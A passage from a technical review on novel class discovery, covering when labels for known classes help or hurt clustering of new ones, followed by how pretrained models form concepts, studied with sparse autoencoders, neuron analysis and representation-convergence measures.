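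δ > (c² − s²) / s

which is 0.225 in this example. (The published analyses mostly normalize the weights first, which gives the same order here.)

If the two mosses are one species, the fern label has helped group a novel class correctly. If they are two species, one that dries green and one that dries brown, the label has wrongly merged them. If the mosses had no links to the ferns, the extra edge would not affect them.

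Color jitter, which made networks lose color information on Clevr-4 in the previous section, has a similar effect. Changing an image's colors gives a green sheet and a brown sheet of the same plant some views in common. This raises s relative to c, and if s exceeds c, the division by plant ranks higher even without labels.

Sun and colleagues analyze a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere, all unlabeled, together with one labeled object. The correct novel class is "red". If the shape links are stronger than the color links, a labeled red cylinder can bring out the division by color, while a gray cylinder changes nothing. If the color links were stronger to begin with, a labeled gray cube can make the model group by shape instead. For the red cylinder to succeed, its link to the red objects must exceed

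t̄ = √[2τ_c(τ_s − τ_c)² / (2τ_c − τ_s)]

where τ_s is the strength of a shape link and τ_c that of a color link, with τ_s between 1 and 1.5 times τ_c. For values of 0.5 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.16. The squared error in predicting which objects are red is 1 without the cylinder, still 0.94 just below the threshold, and zero above it. This sudden switch depends on the representation having only two numbers per image. A larger one could keep both color and shape, and labels would then mainly affect which of them k-means follows.

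This example has only one labeled object, so it can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of adding the image. The CIFAR-100 experiments separate the two by adding the known images both with and without their labels. With 80 known and 20 novel classes, accuracy on the novel classes was 72.7% when the network trained only on the novel images, 68.9% when it also trained on the known images without labels, and 85.9% with the labels. With 50 known and 50 novel classes, the figures were 51.8%, 53.3% and 64.0%.

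For larger graphs, Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error that is roughly proportional to

ignorance × (1 − coverage²)

Ignorance is how much of the correct division of the novel images the representation leaves out. Coverage is the cosine between this missing part and what the labeled images contribute. A coverage of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the original upper limit, and a coverage of 0.9 leaves about a fifth. At low coverage, the theorem guarantees little help, but it does not prove harm because it gives only an upper limit. The proof of harm applies only to the small example.

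### Which classes gain in a mixed pool

Sun, Shi and Li (2023), in *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning*, extend the analysis to pools that also contain known classes. Their method SORL, which improved as He and colleagues added novel images, comes from this work. They measure clustering quality by the spread within classes divided by the distance between them, and ask how labeling one class changes this ratio. A class is sure to benefit if

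connection to the labeled data > similarity within the class − similarity to other classes

In their example, the labeled data are traffic lights, and the unlabeled data contain traffic lights, apples and flowers. Learning that red and green lights belong together can also bring red and green apples together, since apples share these colors and do not cluster well on their own. Flowers have little connection to traffic lights and already form a tight cluster, so the labels help little with them.

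The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes, among other things, that all members of a class are equally connected to the labeled data. It is also hard to check. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's weights can be impossible to compute in practice, and that ordinary cropping and color changes may never turn two dissimilar images into the same view.

### Features that serve both sets of classes

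Chi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Discovery*, ask when novel class discovery is solvable at all. They list four conditions:

- The known and novel classes do not overlap.
- Each set of classes is separable, at least to some degree.
- For each set, some representation with far fewer dimensions preserves this separation.
- At least one representation does so for both sets.

If all four conditions hold, minimizing the total overlap between all classes, known and novel, gives a representation that separates the novel classes as well as possible. Without the fourth condition, the known classes can make the result worse. Suppose the ferns are known and the two mosses are novel. Leaf shape separates the ferns perfectly but leaves an overlap of 0.3 between the mosses, while stem texture separates the mosses perfectly but leaves an overlap of 0.5 between the ferns. The method chooses leaf shape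 because its total overlap is smaller, and so confuses some of the mosses. Without the ferns, it would have chosen stem texture and separated the mosses perfectly.

The total includes the overlap between the true novel classes, which nobody can compute without labels for those classes. "Solvable" therefore means that a suitable representation exists, but an algorithm may still fail to find it.

Chi and colleagues connect the fourth condition to how people collect data. Suppose a botanist goes into a forest for certain plants and also picks up a few unfamiliar ones. The known and novel classes then come from the same setting, and both have leaves, stems and roots. Someone who labels part of a random collection of images might label the animals and leave the cars unlabeled, and those classes have much less in common.

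A newer theory explains how training on labels can merge novel classes even without a contrastive loss. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, study a two-layer network after a single training step. With two equally large known classes, the step adds a direction β to the network, equal to half the difference between the classes' average images. What matters for a novel class with the average image μ is

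β · μ

The sign of the value shows which of the two known classes the novel class is closer to. Training moves two mosses with values of 0.8 and −0.8 apart, but mosses with 0.8 and 0.7 become hard to tell apart because both resemble the same fern. If both values are zero, training does nothing to help distinguish them. Real networks train for many more steps, but experiments on birds, cars and other datasets are consistent with this example. Adding related known classes improved the clustering of unseen classes, while adding dissimilar ones did not.

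### Transfer flow

Li, Otholt and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance*, measure how much the known classes reveal about the novel ones. They train a classifier on the known classes, apply it to the novel images, and compare its predictions for different novel classes. The result is the transfer flow:

T = E[MMD²(p(X) | Y, p(X′) | Y′)]

X and X′ are two random novel images, Y and Y′ are their true classes, and p gives the predicted probabilities of the known classes. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

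Suppose a classifier for three ferns gives one moss average probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another moss 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. In its simplest form, MMD² is the squared distance between these averages, or 0.72. If both mosses are equally common, two random sheets come from different mosses half the time, so the transfer flow is half of 0.72, or 0.36. If both mosses had the same averages, the transfer flow would be zero. Li and colleagues use a version that compares the whole distributions, which is zero only if the fern predictions contain no information about which moss a sheet shows.

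One benchmark uses 240 ImageNet classes, divided into 30 broad groups of eight. Each group has six known classes and two novel ones. In the garment group, for example, the known classes include jeans and sarongs, and the novel ones are swimming trunks and miniskirts. The first 15 groups, which include garments, contain a labeled set of 90 known classes and a pool of 30 novel classes, called A. The other 15, which include fruit and lizards, contain a second labeled set and a second pool, B, of the same sizes.

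Pairing an unlabeled pool with the labeled set from its own groups gives high similarity, and pairing it with the other labeled set gives low similarity. For medium similarity, the labeled set takes half its classes from each of those two sets. The number of known classes is the same in every setting, so it cannot explain differences between them.

### The same images with and without labels

Li and colleagues trained UNO in three ways. The first used only the pool, the second added the known-class images without labels, and the third added them with labels. The table gives clustering accuracy on the novel classes, in percent.

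| Pool | Similarity | Transfer flow | Pool only | Known images, no labels | Known images with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 0.71 | 70.5 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| A | Medium | 0.54 | 70.5 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| A | Low | 0.36 | 70.5 | 80.3 | 77.2 |
| B | High | 0.72 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
| B | Medium | 0.50 | 71.9 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
| B | Low | 0.33 | 71.9 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

The labeled set helped in every row. Even the worst result with labels is more than five points above the result from the pool alone. But much of the improvement came from the set's images rather than their labels. In both low-similarity settings, the model did better with these images when their labels were left out, by eight points on pool B.

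High similarity did not guarantee a gain from labels. Labels added more than four points on pool A, but the 0.8-point difference on pool B is within the variation between runs. The transfer flow was almost the same in both cases, so it does not predict by itself whether labels will help. Training without labels already reached 89.2% on pool B, which left less room for improvement.

AutoNovel did worse with labels in every comparison, losing about 10 to 14 points on the ImageNet benchmark even when the known and novel classes were highly similar. The cause must be something other than dissimilar classes, perhaps the way AutoNovel uses the labels. With labels, NCL, a method that combines pair verdicts with contrastive learning, lost 2 to 8 points on ImageNet but gained 2.5 points on CIFAR-100, which was randomly split into 50 known and 50 novel classes.

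On the same CIFAR-100 split, adding labels for the known classes lowered UNO's score from 64.1% to 62.2% but raised the score of Sun and colleagues' spectral method from 53.3% to 64.0%. Both methods used a ResNet18 and scored similarly with labels, but the spectral method did much worse without them. Labels can therefore look more valuable than they are when a method's self-supervised training is weak.

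The comparison by Li and colleagues also changes more than the labels. Standard UNO starts with supervised training on the labeled images alone, while the version without labels starts with long self-supervised training on all the images. A further experiment separates the effect of pretraining from that of later training. At low similarity, switching UNO to self-supervised pretraining but keeping the labels for later training gained about two points. Dropping the labels from later training too gained only about one more, so most of the harm in that setting came from pretraining on labels.

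### Newer pretrained networks

All these results come from small networks that the researchers trained themselves. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with DINOv2 or its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), so it is unknown how much the effect has shrunk.

Similarity between the known and new classes should matter somewhat less when a model also learns from other data. When Li and colleagues ran k-means on a representation trained only on the known classes, accuracy on pool A fell from 41.1% at high similarity to 23.3% at low similarity. The accuracy of UNO, which also learns from the pool, fell only from 83.9% to 77.2%. If a network is pretrained on millions of varied images, its features should likewise depend less on the known classes.

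Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025), in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, took ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on some of the bird species in CUB, and clustered the others. Known species from the same families as the novel ones gave no consistent advantage over species from other families. However, ImageNet already includes many birds, and all the known classes were birds, so this tests a much smaller difference than the one between fruit and garments. *Few-shot Novel Category Discovery* (2025) compared more distant classes. It reports lower accuracy when a model was transferred between birds and cars, but no significant loss when it was transferred between either of these and the general classes of ImageNet-100.

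The 2022 baseline for mixed pools suggests that labels can still mislead a pretrained network. The baseline started from DINO, and training on the labels alone made the network worse at separating CIFAR-100's novel classes. Labels helped slightly when they were combined with the self-supervised loss.

Researchers still design methods to address this problem. *VLM-NCD* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for learning their features from a limited set of known classes. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) divides part of its network into two equal groups of modules, one for known classes and one for novel ones. An extra loss sends videos to the matching group so that novel classes get enough training signal. The model uses its own pseudo-labels to identify which unlabeled videos are novel, so early mistakes could send videos to the wrong group.

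Labels still help even with better pretraining. With DINOv2, methods that used labels did far better than k-means on cars and aircraft. In both datasets, the known and novel classes come from the same narrow domain, where labels are most likely to direct the model to the right details.

### Deciding without the true labels

Computing transfer flow requires the true classes of the novel images, which a botanist with an unsorted stack does not have. Li and colleagues therefore propose pseudo transfer flow, which clusters the pool, treats the clusters as the true classes, and measures how different their representations are. The user computes it for a network trained with labels and for a self-supervised one, then chooses the approach with the higher value.

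| Pool | Similarity | With labels | Self-supervised | More accurate approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 1.21 | 0.96 | With labels |
| A | Medium | 1.03 | 1.14 | No clear difference |
| A | Low | 0.99 | 1.05 | Self-supervised |
| B | High | 1.21 | 0.96 | No clear difference |
| B | Medium | 0.98 | 1.19 | Self-supervised |
| B | Low | 0.96 | 1.25 | Self-supervised |

The measure chose correctly in all four settings where the choice made a clear difference. Following it would have given UNO an average accuracy of 83.8% over the six settings. Always using the labels would have given 81.7% and never using them 83.2%, so the measure was only slightly better than always ignoring the labels.

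Pseudo transfer flow also gives high scores to clear clusters, whatever they are based on. In the example with the gray cube, the label would produce neat groups by shape and probably a high score, although the correct class was "red". The measure may show which representation has more structure, but not whether the user wants that structure.

Another option is to use the labels at reduced strength. In the experiment with self-supervised pretraining, Li and colleagues gave each labeled image the target

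y = α · y_true + (1 − α) · y_pseudo

where y_pseudo is the model's own pseudo-label and α is the weight of the true one. At low similarity, α = 0.25 was two to three points better than either using the labels fully or ignoring them, and about five points better than standard UNO. At high similarity, accuracy rose as α increased. At medium similarity, the choice made little difference. A low weight therefore seems a reasonable choice when the known classes are only distantly related to the pool.

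A botanist could answer the question more directly by judging whether each of a few hundred pairs of sheets from the pool shows the same species, then checking which model's groupings match those judgments more often. Unlike pseudo transfer flow, this would detect a model that sorts neatly by the wrong property. Rare species would appear in few of the pairs, so the result would mostly reflect how well each model groups the common ones.

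Labeling more known classes brings diminishing returns. Sarkar and colleagues varied the number of known classes in dSprites, a set of simple computer-generated shapes, with classes defined by properties such as position or orientation. In most of their experiments, accuracy on the novel classes rose quickly at first and then leveled off. It leveled off at a lower value when the novel classes lay outside the range of the known ones, for example at positions farther to one side. Labeling more classes within the known range did not make up for this, so labeling a class unlike the known ones might help more than labeling another similar one.

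## How pretraining forms concepts without labels

K-means clustering of DINOv2's representations separated many of the bird species in CUB, although DINOv2 was trained without labels. The network must therefore have learned which differences matter from its training task. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Any distinction between contexts that makes the next token easier to predict can lower the training loss, whether or not people have a name for it.

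### Why prediction favors some distinctions

Suppose a collection of texts mentions four plants equally often in the phrase "The … releases its". The table gives the probability of the next word.

| Plant | "spores" | "seeds" |
|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fern | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Poppy | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Daisy | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A model that can't tell the plants apart does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. If it separates moss and fern from poppy and daisy, it can lower the loss to 0.33. Separating moss from fern as well gains nothing here, because the same words follow both. The saving of 0.37 is the mutual information between the group, C, and the next word, W:

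I(C; W) = H(W) − H(W | C)

H(W) is the entropy of the next word, and H(W | C) is the entropy that remains once the group C is known. Representing the difference between plants that reproduce by spores and other plants can help the model predict the next word, even though nobody has labeled the plants this way.

To see how training brings moss and fern together, let the model represent each context by a single number, h. It gives "spores" a score of h and "seeds" a score of −h, so the softmax probability of "spores" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−2h)). Gradient descent with a step size of 1 changes h for moss or fern by

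2(0.9 − p)

If moss starts at 0.2 and fern at −0.1, their probabilities for "spores" are 0.60 and 0.45. Fern moves more because it is further from the target, and after one step both are at 0.80. Further steps take both toward 1.10, where the probability is 0.9, while poppy and daisy approach −1.10. Moss and fern end up with the same representation because they have the same continuations.

Real representations contain many numbers, and other sentences train the model to distinguish moss from fern. For example, ferns have roots but mosses do not, so their representations can share a position along one direction and differ along another.

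How often a distinction applies also matters. If the spore distinction reduces the loss by 0.37 on one token in a million, it lowers the average loss less than a distinction that reduces the loss by 0.001 on one token in a thousand. A network with limited capacity may therefore fail to learn rare categories, even ones that are very informative when they occur.

Words that follow similar contexts also come to have similar representations. A language model's last matrix, the readout, has one row of numbers for every token, and the model scores a token by comparing its row with the final representation of the context. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how, with each prediction, training pulls the correct token's row toward the context's representation and pushes all other rows away from it. Over many predictions, the rows of related words move in shared directions.

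When a network learns to match altered views of an image, the other view plays the role that the next word plays for a language model. Images linked in the augmentation graph then correspond to contexts with the same continuations. The difference is that the designer chooses the alterations, while the continuations come from the text.

This argument explains why a distinction is worth learning, but feature suppression can still keep a network from learning it. The argument also doesn't predict whether the network will store the distinction in a single unit, along a direction involving many units, or in a more complicated arrangement. The early evidence came from single units, which were the easiest to inspect.

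### Early cases, 2012 to 2021

In 2012, Le and colleagues trained a network with about a billion connections to reconstruct 10 million still images from YouTube videos. They then tested each unit as a detector. The best unit for cat faces distinguished them from other images with about 75% accuracy, compared with about 65% for always answering "no cat". The best unit for human faces reached 82%. The training used no labels, but the researchers needed labeled test images to find these units, and they had decided in advance to look for cats and faces.

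Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. More surprisingly, one of its 4,096 units, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was positive or negative. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews, respectively. The prediction argument explains this well, because a reviewer's opinion affects word choice throughout a review.

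In 2021, Caron and colleagues found object outlines in the attention maps of DINO, a network trained on images without labels. These maps record how much weight the network gives each patch of an image. The researchers compared them with outlines drawn by people and measured the overlap as the shared area divided by the total area the two shapes cover. The overlap was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same kind of network trained with class labels, and 22.0% for one with random weights. A network can learn to name the object in a picture without finding its edges, which may be why DINO did better than the network trained with labels.

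Units in CLIP connected pictures with words. Goh and colleagues (2021) described one that responded to photographs of spiders, images of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. This could cause errors, as when CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. CLIP is weaker evidence that models form categories without labels, because its training captions already name many of the things in the pictures.

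### Sparse autoencoders

Many units seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores them as overlapping directions. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate these directions.

An SAE learns to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this common version:

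z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

x is a vector of the model's activity, for example at one word of a text. The encoder, W_enc, turns it into a longer list of feature values, z. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero. The decoder, W_dec, has one direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to produce the reconstruction, x̂. The b terms are learned offsets. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖². An older version has no TopK and adds a penalty, λ Σ|z_i|, which also favors solutions with few active features.

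For example, suppose x is (1.6, 1.2) and the SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). It could reconstruct x perfectly from the first two with values of 1.6 and 1.2, or from (0.8, 0.6) alone with a value of 2. The sparsity penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single feature, so the SAE uses the single feature. If (0.8, 0.6) stands for something like "releases spores", the SAE has a feature for a concept that neither of the original units represents alone. But the reconstruction error is zero either way, so only the penalty favors this description.

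SAEs had some success with image models too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1, an older network in which researchers had found units that detect curves. The SAEs revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand. Researchers usually give a language model some texts in which a feature is strongly active and others in which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. A language model then uses this description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, and the description scores well if the predictions match the feature's real activity. But a single description can be too broad. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues this about individual neurons, many of which respond to several distinct patterns.

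Even a good description of when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does, so Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, removed single features from two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. To remove feature i, with value z_i and direction d_i, they subtracted z_i d_i from the model's activations and let the rest of the computation continue.

Liu and Deng chose features whose directions raise the scores of closely related tokens, such as "ice", "chilled" and "freezer". They compared the effect of removing each one with that of removing a feature of the same size that was active at the same position but had no such group of tokens. Removing the chosen feature changed the score of its main token more than removing the comparison feature did in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1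 for the chosen features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. This is good evidence that the chosen features affect the output as predicted. However, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models they examined met their criteria for a coherent group of tokens.

The opposite test, called steering, raises a feature's value to check whether the output changes as the feature's description suggests. In 2024, Anthropic raised the value of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in most of its answers.

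### Concepts during pretraining

He and colleagues followed categories through training by studying the readout of a language model at 32 checkpoints. Separate sparse autoencoders for each checkpoint would have been hard to compare, so the researchers fitted a single set of features to all the checkpoints at once. Each feature covers a fixed set of candidate tokens and has a separate direction vector for every checkpoint. When that vector gets longer, the feature has more influence on the scores of its tokens.

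They applied the method to OLMo-2-7B and to three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. In all four models, the readout changed most within the first few percent of training. To find out what the readout was learning, they used WordNet, a database that sorts English words into broad categories such as animals. For each of 35 categories, they trained a probe on two-thirds of the readout rows and tested it on the rest.

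In Pythia, the categories became readable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The researchers checked whether simpler properties, including a word's length and frequency, could explain this. The early timing fits the prediction argument, because a broad category such as "animal" helps with many predictions. But WordNet contains only categories people had already defined, so the probes could not detect any others.

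A model can also represent a distinction before its output reflects it. After 1,000 steps of training, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". When He and colleagues passed the same internal representation to the readout from the end of training, "are" became the more likely continuation. The hidden layers already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early readout could not yet use this information. In small models trained from scratch, raising the learning rate for the readout alone closed this gap sooner. The researchers trained each of these models only once, but the result suggests that a concept can form before tests of a model's output detect it.

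*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. Someone who examined only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Small versions might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. A model's capacity thus affects how specific its categories are.

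### Concepts nobody had specified

People can use these tools to look for concepts, including familiar ones, without specifying them in advance. Peng and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which researchers trained SAEs on news headlines and asked which features predicted how many readers would engage with a headline. The features included protest, economic inequality and direct requests to the reader. Another SAE, trained on speeches in the US Congress, had one feature for criticism of Congress's failure to act and another for people named Katie or Kathryn.

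A biological example comes closer to a category that was also new to people. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* reports finding a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease in an epigenomic model, which learns from chemical marks on DNA. The biomarker's values formed a clean curve inside the model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire researchers co-wrote, uses the more careful term "candidate biomarkers" for what seems to be the same work. Researchers can use such a pattern to decide what to measure, but they need data from patients to learn whether it is useful for diagnosis.

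### Different seeds, different features

An SAE that finds the concepts a model really uses should find them again when retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on activity from the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

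The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still did not occur in the other eight. For a larger SAE, with 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, the overlap between two seeds was 30%.

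Some features found with only one seed had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The closest available partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

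The overlap between SAEs depends on how they are designed and trained. It fell as SAEs got larger and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older penalty shared more features than those with TopK. Earlier work with small SAEs of the older kind had found that more than 90% of features were shared. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) also shows that restrictions on an SAE's encoder affect how much the directions of its active features overlap. The designer of an SAE therefore helps determine which features it finds.

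In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. This higher figure doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because these SAEs had only 16,384 features and the researchers compared only the decoder's directions. Most features returned either in nearly every run or in almost none.

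Removing stable features made the model's predictions much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features, to make up for their lower activity, had only a modest effect. The unstable features also had shallower descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions and 11.3% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones.

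A feature's stability alone does not show that a model learned a concept. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights still produced features with plausible descriptions. Those models had learned nothing, so the patterns must have come from the text or from the tools. Removing or steering the feature is a better test.

### Concepts that form curves

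Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features occupied much the same region of the model's activity in every run, although the individual directions in it changed, so the features were not simply noise. Bhalla and colleagues offer an explanation. An SAE describes each concept as a direction, but many concepts take a range of values and lie along curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds.

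Researchers found that activity in Llama-3.1-8B forms shapes for ages, temperatures, colors and days of the week. The days form a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. When the researchers gradually moved the model's activity from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, its output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the loop affects what the model does.

SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features from the same loop. Suppose the days lie on a circle in a plane. An SAE could cover the plane with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Feature values cannot be negative, but any point on the circle is still a weighted sum of at most two of these directions. With another seed, the directions could be at 60, 180 and 300 degrees and reconstruct the circle equally well. The nearest directions from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity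 is 0.5. If features count as shared only when their similarity is at least 0.7, the two SAEs share none, although both reconstruct the circle perfectly.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a small, fixed group of features can capture a whole curve under suitable conditions. In practice, the SAEs they tested often divided curves among many features that overlapped irregularly. One feature might respond to only part of the week, and steering with it could push the model's activity off the loop. They recommend looking for groups of features rather than single ones. Their method records which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, and it found both known curves and some new ones.

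Probes, SAEs and the copying of activity between inputs may give partial views of a common structure. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from a formula in which each word is bound to its role in the sentence, so that "chef" as the subject differs from "chef" as the object. From this formula they derive versions of all three tools that work about as well as the usual ones. Their sentences all had the same simple form and used 77 occupations and five verbs, so it is unclear whether the formula also describes ordinary text.

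### The return to individual neurons

Neurons don't depend on the random seed used in the analysis, because they are part of the model and don't have to be learned by a second network. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early cases and that most neurons can be understood directly. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% had two related jobs. The checks left 2% to 4% not yet understood.

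In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and the definition of a "job" probably all contribute to the change. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one accepts as a single thing.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic tests with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Turning off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions written by AI agents, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text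 on a similar subject. In a harder test, the researchers turned neurons off and replaced their activity with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

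There is still disagreement about how far these results go. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), an author writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

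Each of those neurons could still have one clear function, so the finding does not refute Cammarata's 90%. But it means that a full explanation of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. Using an SAE would not necessarily shorten the explanation, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features are.

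Working with neurons doesn't fully remove the tool's influence either. Researchers must still decide which activations are strong enough to count and how to describe them. If the loop for the days of the week involves many neurons, describing each neuron separately may miss it. The claim that a category belongs to the model rather than to the tool is strongest when several methods find the category and changing it alters the output as expected. The next section covers the separate questions of whether the same category would form in another model and whether it matches one that people use.

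### Finding concepts and testing for them

SAEs have done poorly in tests where researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the language model's activity directly. In another evaluation, of 500 concepts, the SAE did worse than simple methods such as asking a language model whether a text contained the concept. Prompting and further training also worked better than SAEs for steering. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would prioritize SAEs less.

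Peng and colleagues reply that these tests measure the wrong use. Someone who can name a concept can collect examples of it and train a classifier on the original activity, which contains all the information available to the SAE and usually more. This doesn't work for a researcher who is trying to find out which concepts predict a disease or how a model does addition. An SAE can give that researcher a list of candidates to test by other means.

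Tests on neurons gave similar results. In their *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without any labeled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. They also helped an auditor who did not know in advance what to look for to find hidden behaviors that came from later training.

The defense also makes the dependence on seeds less damaging. If a feature predicts a disease in new patients, it is useful even if another SAE would have divided the same activity differently. Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence, because a run with another seed might have found it. Combining features from several runs should help. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs this way, and they were more stable and reconstructed the model's activity almost as well. A botanist using these tools on a model trained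 on plant images could treat each recurring feature as a possible species, then examine the sheets to check.

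## Whether pretrained models form the categories people use

Two networks trained by different laboratories on different data might both separate ferns from mosses, or each might divide the plants in its own way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Critics reply that the agreement is partial, depends on how it is measured, or comes from shared training data, much of which people wrote.

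### Why models might converge

Many groupings can fit unlabeled data equally well, so something besides the data would have to narrow the choice. Huh and colleagues think a growing number of tasks does this. Sorting herbarium sheets by paper color may help a model guess which museum they came from, but it won't help the model predict where the plants grow or how they reproduce. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best available representation, and deep networks tend to favor simple solutions.

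They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Some contrastive methods learn a representation in which the similarity of two observations equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose ferns and mosses each make up 10% of observations. If they were unrelated, 1% of nearby pairs would be a fern followed by a moss. If the real figure is 4%, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 4, or 1.39. A model that learns from photographs and one that learns from text would both arrive at 1.39 if every event had exactly one photograph and one description. Real data don't meet this condition, because the word "fern" fits millions of different photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share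 may limit how far models converge.

### Neighbor overlap

Their main measure compares which inputs each model places close together. For input i, it takes the k nearest neighbors in model A and in model B and computes

s_i = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The final score is the average over all inputs. Researchers compare an image model with a language model by giving the image model the pictures and the language model the captions.

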